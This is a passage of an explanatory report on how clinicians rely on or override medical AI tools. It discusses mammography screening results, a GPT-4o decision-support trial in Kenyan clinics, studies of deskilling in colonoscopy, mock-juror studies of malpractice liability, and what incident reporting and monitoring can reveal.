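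With AI, screening found 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without AI, it found 5.0 of about 6.8, or 74%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Many missed cancers would later appear as interval cancers, so this is good evidence that over-reliance did not outweigh the AI's benefits in that programme. It does not rule out some harm, because the confidence interval includes up to 18% more interval cancers with AI, or about 0.3 per 1,000 women. That is roughly the number of extra missed cancers one would expect from the fall in detection in the NHS experiment.

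The totals also don't show whether radiologists caught the AI's errors. When an interval cancer appears, the AI and the radiologist may both have missed it, the radiologist may have dismissed the AI's mark, or the cancer may not have been visible yet. Telling these cases apart requires reviewing the original mammograms and the AI's marks.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) directly examined how clinicians responded to wrong advice. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. For 52 of them, GPT-4o checked their notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officers could ignore any of its advice.

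The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The difference probably reversed after adjustment because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

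The adjusted result could be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Combining the counts in the paper's flow diagram gives the clinicians' responses:

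| Experts' rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians ignored bad alerts nearly twice as often as good ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed about one in five of each kind. Partial following is hard to interpret, because a clinician may have taken only the harmless part of a bad recommendation. The experts thought clinicians had responded wrongly to 716 of the 1,000 alerts, nearly always by ignoring good advice or following only part of it. As in Cabitza's experiments, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

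The review did not cover green signals, so it cannot show how often the AI approved a mistake or whether clinicians then stopped checking for mistakes.

Penda already had regular clinical audits, peer review and feedback for its clinicians, so the trial measured what AI added to a supervised service. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more where care is worse. It might also do more harm there, because fewer people would check the clinicians' decisions.

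Clinicians with AI also had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But they could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been only in what they wrote. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) evaluated a similar kind of support at two Nigerian clinics, using on-site physicians and laboratory tests as a stricter check.

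Earlier work at Penda also found better results for errors than for patient outcomes. OpenAI, which supplied the model and took part in the research, reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in a study of 39,849 visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that the tool's advice led clinicians to remove all the risk in their original notes in only 8% of visits. It also reports an "asymmetric adoption of harmful versus beneficial outputs" and calls for local guardrails.

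### Whether unaided skill fades

A clinician can catch an AI tool's errors only if she can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

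Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done on days without AI. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

A heavier workload is another possible cause, besides loss of skill. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the workload may have tired the endoscopists or left them less time. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

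On days when they used AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. This was also below the original 28.4%, although the difference could be due to chance. Something may have lowered detection on days both with and without AI. A loss of skill could have caused this, but busier schedules or different patients would have had the same effect.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. An unusually high rate in a small group often falls somewhat later by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

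Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a changed habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

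| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced endoscopists also had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

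The two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. That would not help a hospital that uses AI every day. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived. People may improve with practice over three years, so that study is not conclusive either.

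The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit because doctors may do worse than usual on the days they work without AI.

### Lawsuits and the willingness to override

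A doctor who thinks the AI is wrong may still hesitate to overrule it if she fears a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes research with mock jurors that gives her some reason to worry. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the main study in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

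The 1,334 participants, acting as jurors, each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

| Jurors who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
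|---|---|---|
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who misses disease therefore faces more legal risk if the AI found it, which gives her a reason to accept the AI's positive findings. Even if she is 95% sure that a flagged spot is harmless, she can protect herself by ordering another scan that is probably unnecessary. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine". If neither she nor the AI finds anything, she has some protection, although she could still be sued for missing disease.

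Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the brain-bleed case, the share fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when the researchers told them that half of the AI's positive findings were wrong. When the AI had missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third after jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

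The study's participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case. The radiologist had missed something in every version, so the study does not cover a doctor who accepts a false alarm and harms a patient with unnecessary treatment. It also tested jurors rather than doctors. Sánchez considers it plausible but untested that AI increases defensive testing.

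The way a radiologist uses AI may also affect how jurors judge her. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, with 282 participants, about another brain bleed that the AI had found and the radiologist had missed. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had read the scan once, with AI, than if she had read it without AI and then again with it.

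Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to ask radiologists to read images before seeing the AI's output. Experiments have not shown that this reliably keeps people from abandoning correct answers, so it may help radiologists defend themselves in court more than it helps patients.

### Protection or blame

Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins researchers, who warn that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They report that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Instructions could shift more responsibility to physicians. If a manual includes a warning that an AI image reader misses one cancer in ten, a lawyer can argue that the radiologist knew about the risk, even though the warning did not help her find the cancer.

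Instructions that state a tool's error rates could also help a radiologist in court. Mock jurors in a study by Bernstein's team were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, and the manufacturer's figures would be good evidence of those rates. But the researchers gave jurors a very high false-alarm rate. If a tool's positive findings were wrong only 5% of the time, jurors who knew this might judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling one.

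A warning about an older scanner can still protect patients because the radiologist can act on it, but a warning she can't act on mainly affects who is at fault afterwards. Nobody has compared hospitals with and without such warnings, so there is no direct evidence on how often they protect patients.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A liability shield would make it less risky for doctors to override an AI tool, but it could also weaken their incentive to check the tool's output.

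Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation, and to give a better reason than "the AI said so". Such notes might protect doctors, and hospitals would also learn from them which outputs their staff distrust.

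### What incident reports and monitoring can reveal

Incident reports can bring together cases that look isolated to the people involved. A radiologist may dismiss one strange result on a scan from an older machine, but five similar reports from different hospitals would suggest a fault in the AI tool.

Incident reports are less useful for omission errors. If a doctor acts on a false alert, the record can show both the alert and what she did, but if the AI gives no alert and she misses the disease, the record may show only her mistake. Karraz and Shahin (2026) argue in *MDEF-AI* that incident reporting systems largely miss the AI's part in such errors. Hospitals could test this hypothesis by storing the AI's output for every patient, including those with no alert, and checking it whenever someone reports a missed diagnosis.

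Karraz and Shahin also argue that making clinicians commit to their own answer first cannot help when no alert triggers that step. This is true only if the step depends on an alert. The software could require an answer in every case, as several experiments did, but this would take more time.

Even complete incident reports would not give a hospital an error rate, because it would also need to count the cases that went well. Suppose an update raises the share of cancers that an image-reading tool misses from 10% to 15%. A radiologist who screens 5,000 women a year will see about 30 cancers, and the tool will now miss four or five of them instead of three. She could not tell whether the increase was due to chance. Twenty such radiologists would see about 600 cancers, and the tool's misses would rise from 60 to 90, far more than chance would explain. But to count the misses, someone would have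 to link the screening results to later diagnoses.

Monitoring can also reveal unfairness that a doctor cannot see from one patient's score. Sánchez describes an audit, using data on 49,618 people, of a US program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a measure of illness. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

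Once the AI Act's duties for deployers apply, hospitals in the EU will have to monitor high-risk tools. They can easily log how often clinicians override a tool, but that rate can mislead them. A low rate is ambiguous, as it was for the radiologists checking for blood clots, and a high rate may mean that clinicians are alert or just tired of false alarms. Someone has to check a sample of the cases, as the Kenyan experts did with red alerts, and the sample should include cases where the tool found nothing.

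The sample also has to be large enough. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases while introducing the first version of its tool. An audit of that size can reveal common problems, but even if it found no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Sánchez suggests that hospitals also test clinicians' unaided performance at regular intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period. An endoscopist who did 200 a year would take four years to do that many, so hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors and could seldom tell whether any one doctor had lost skill.
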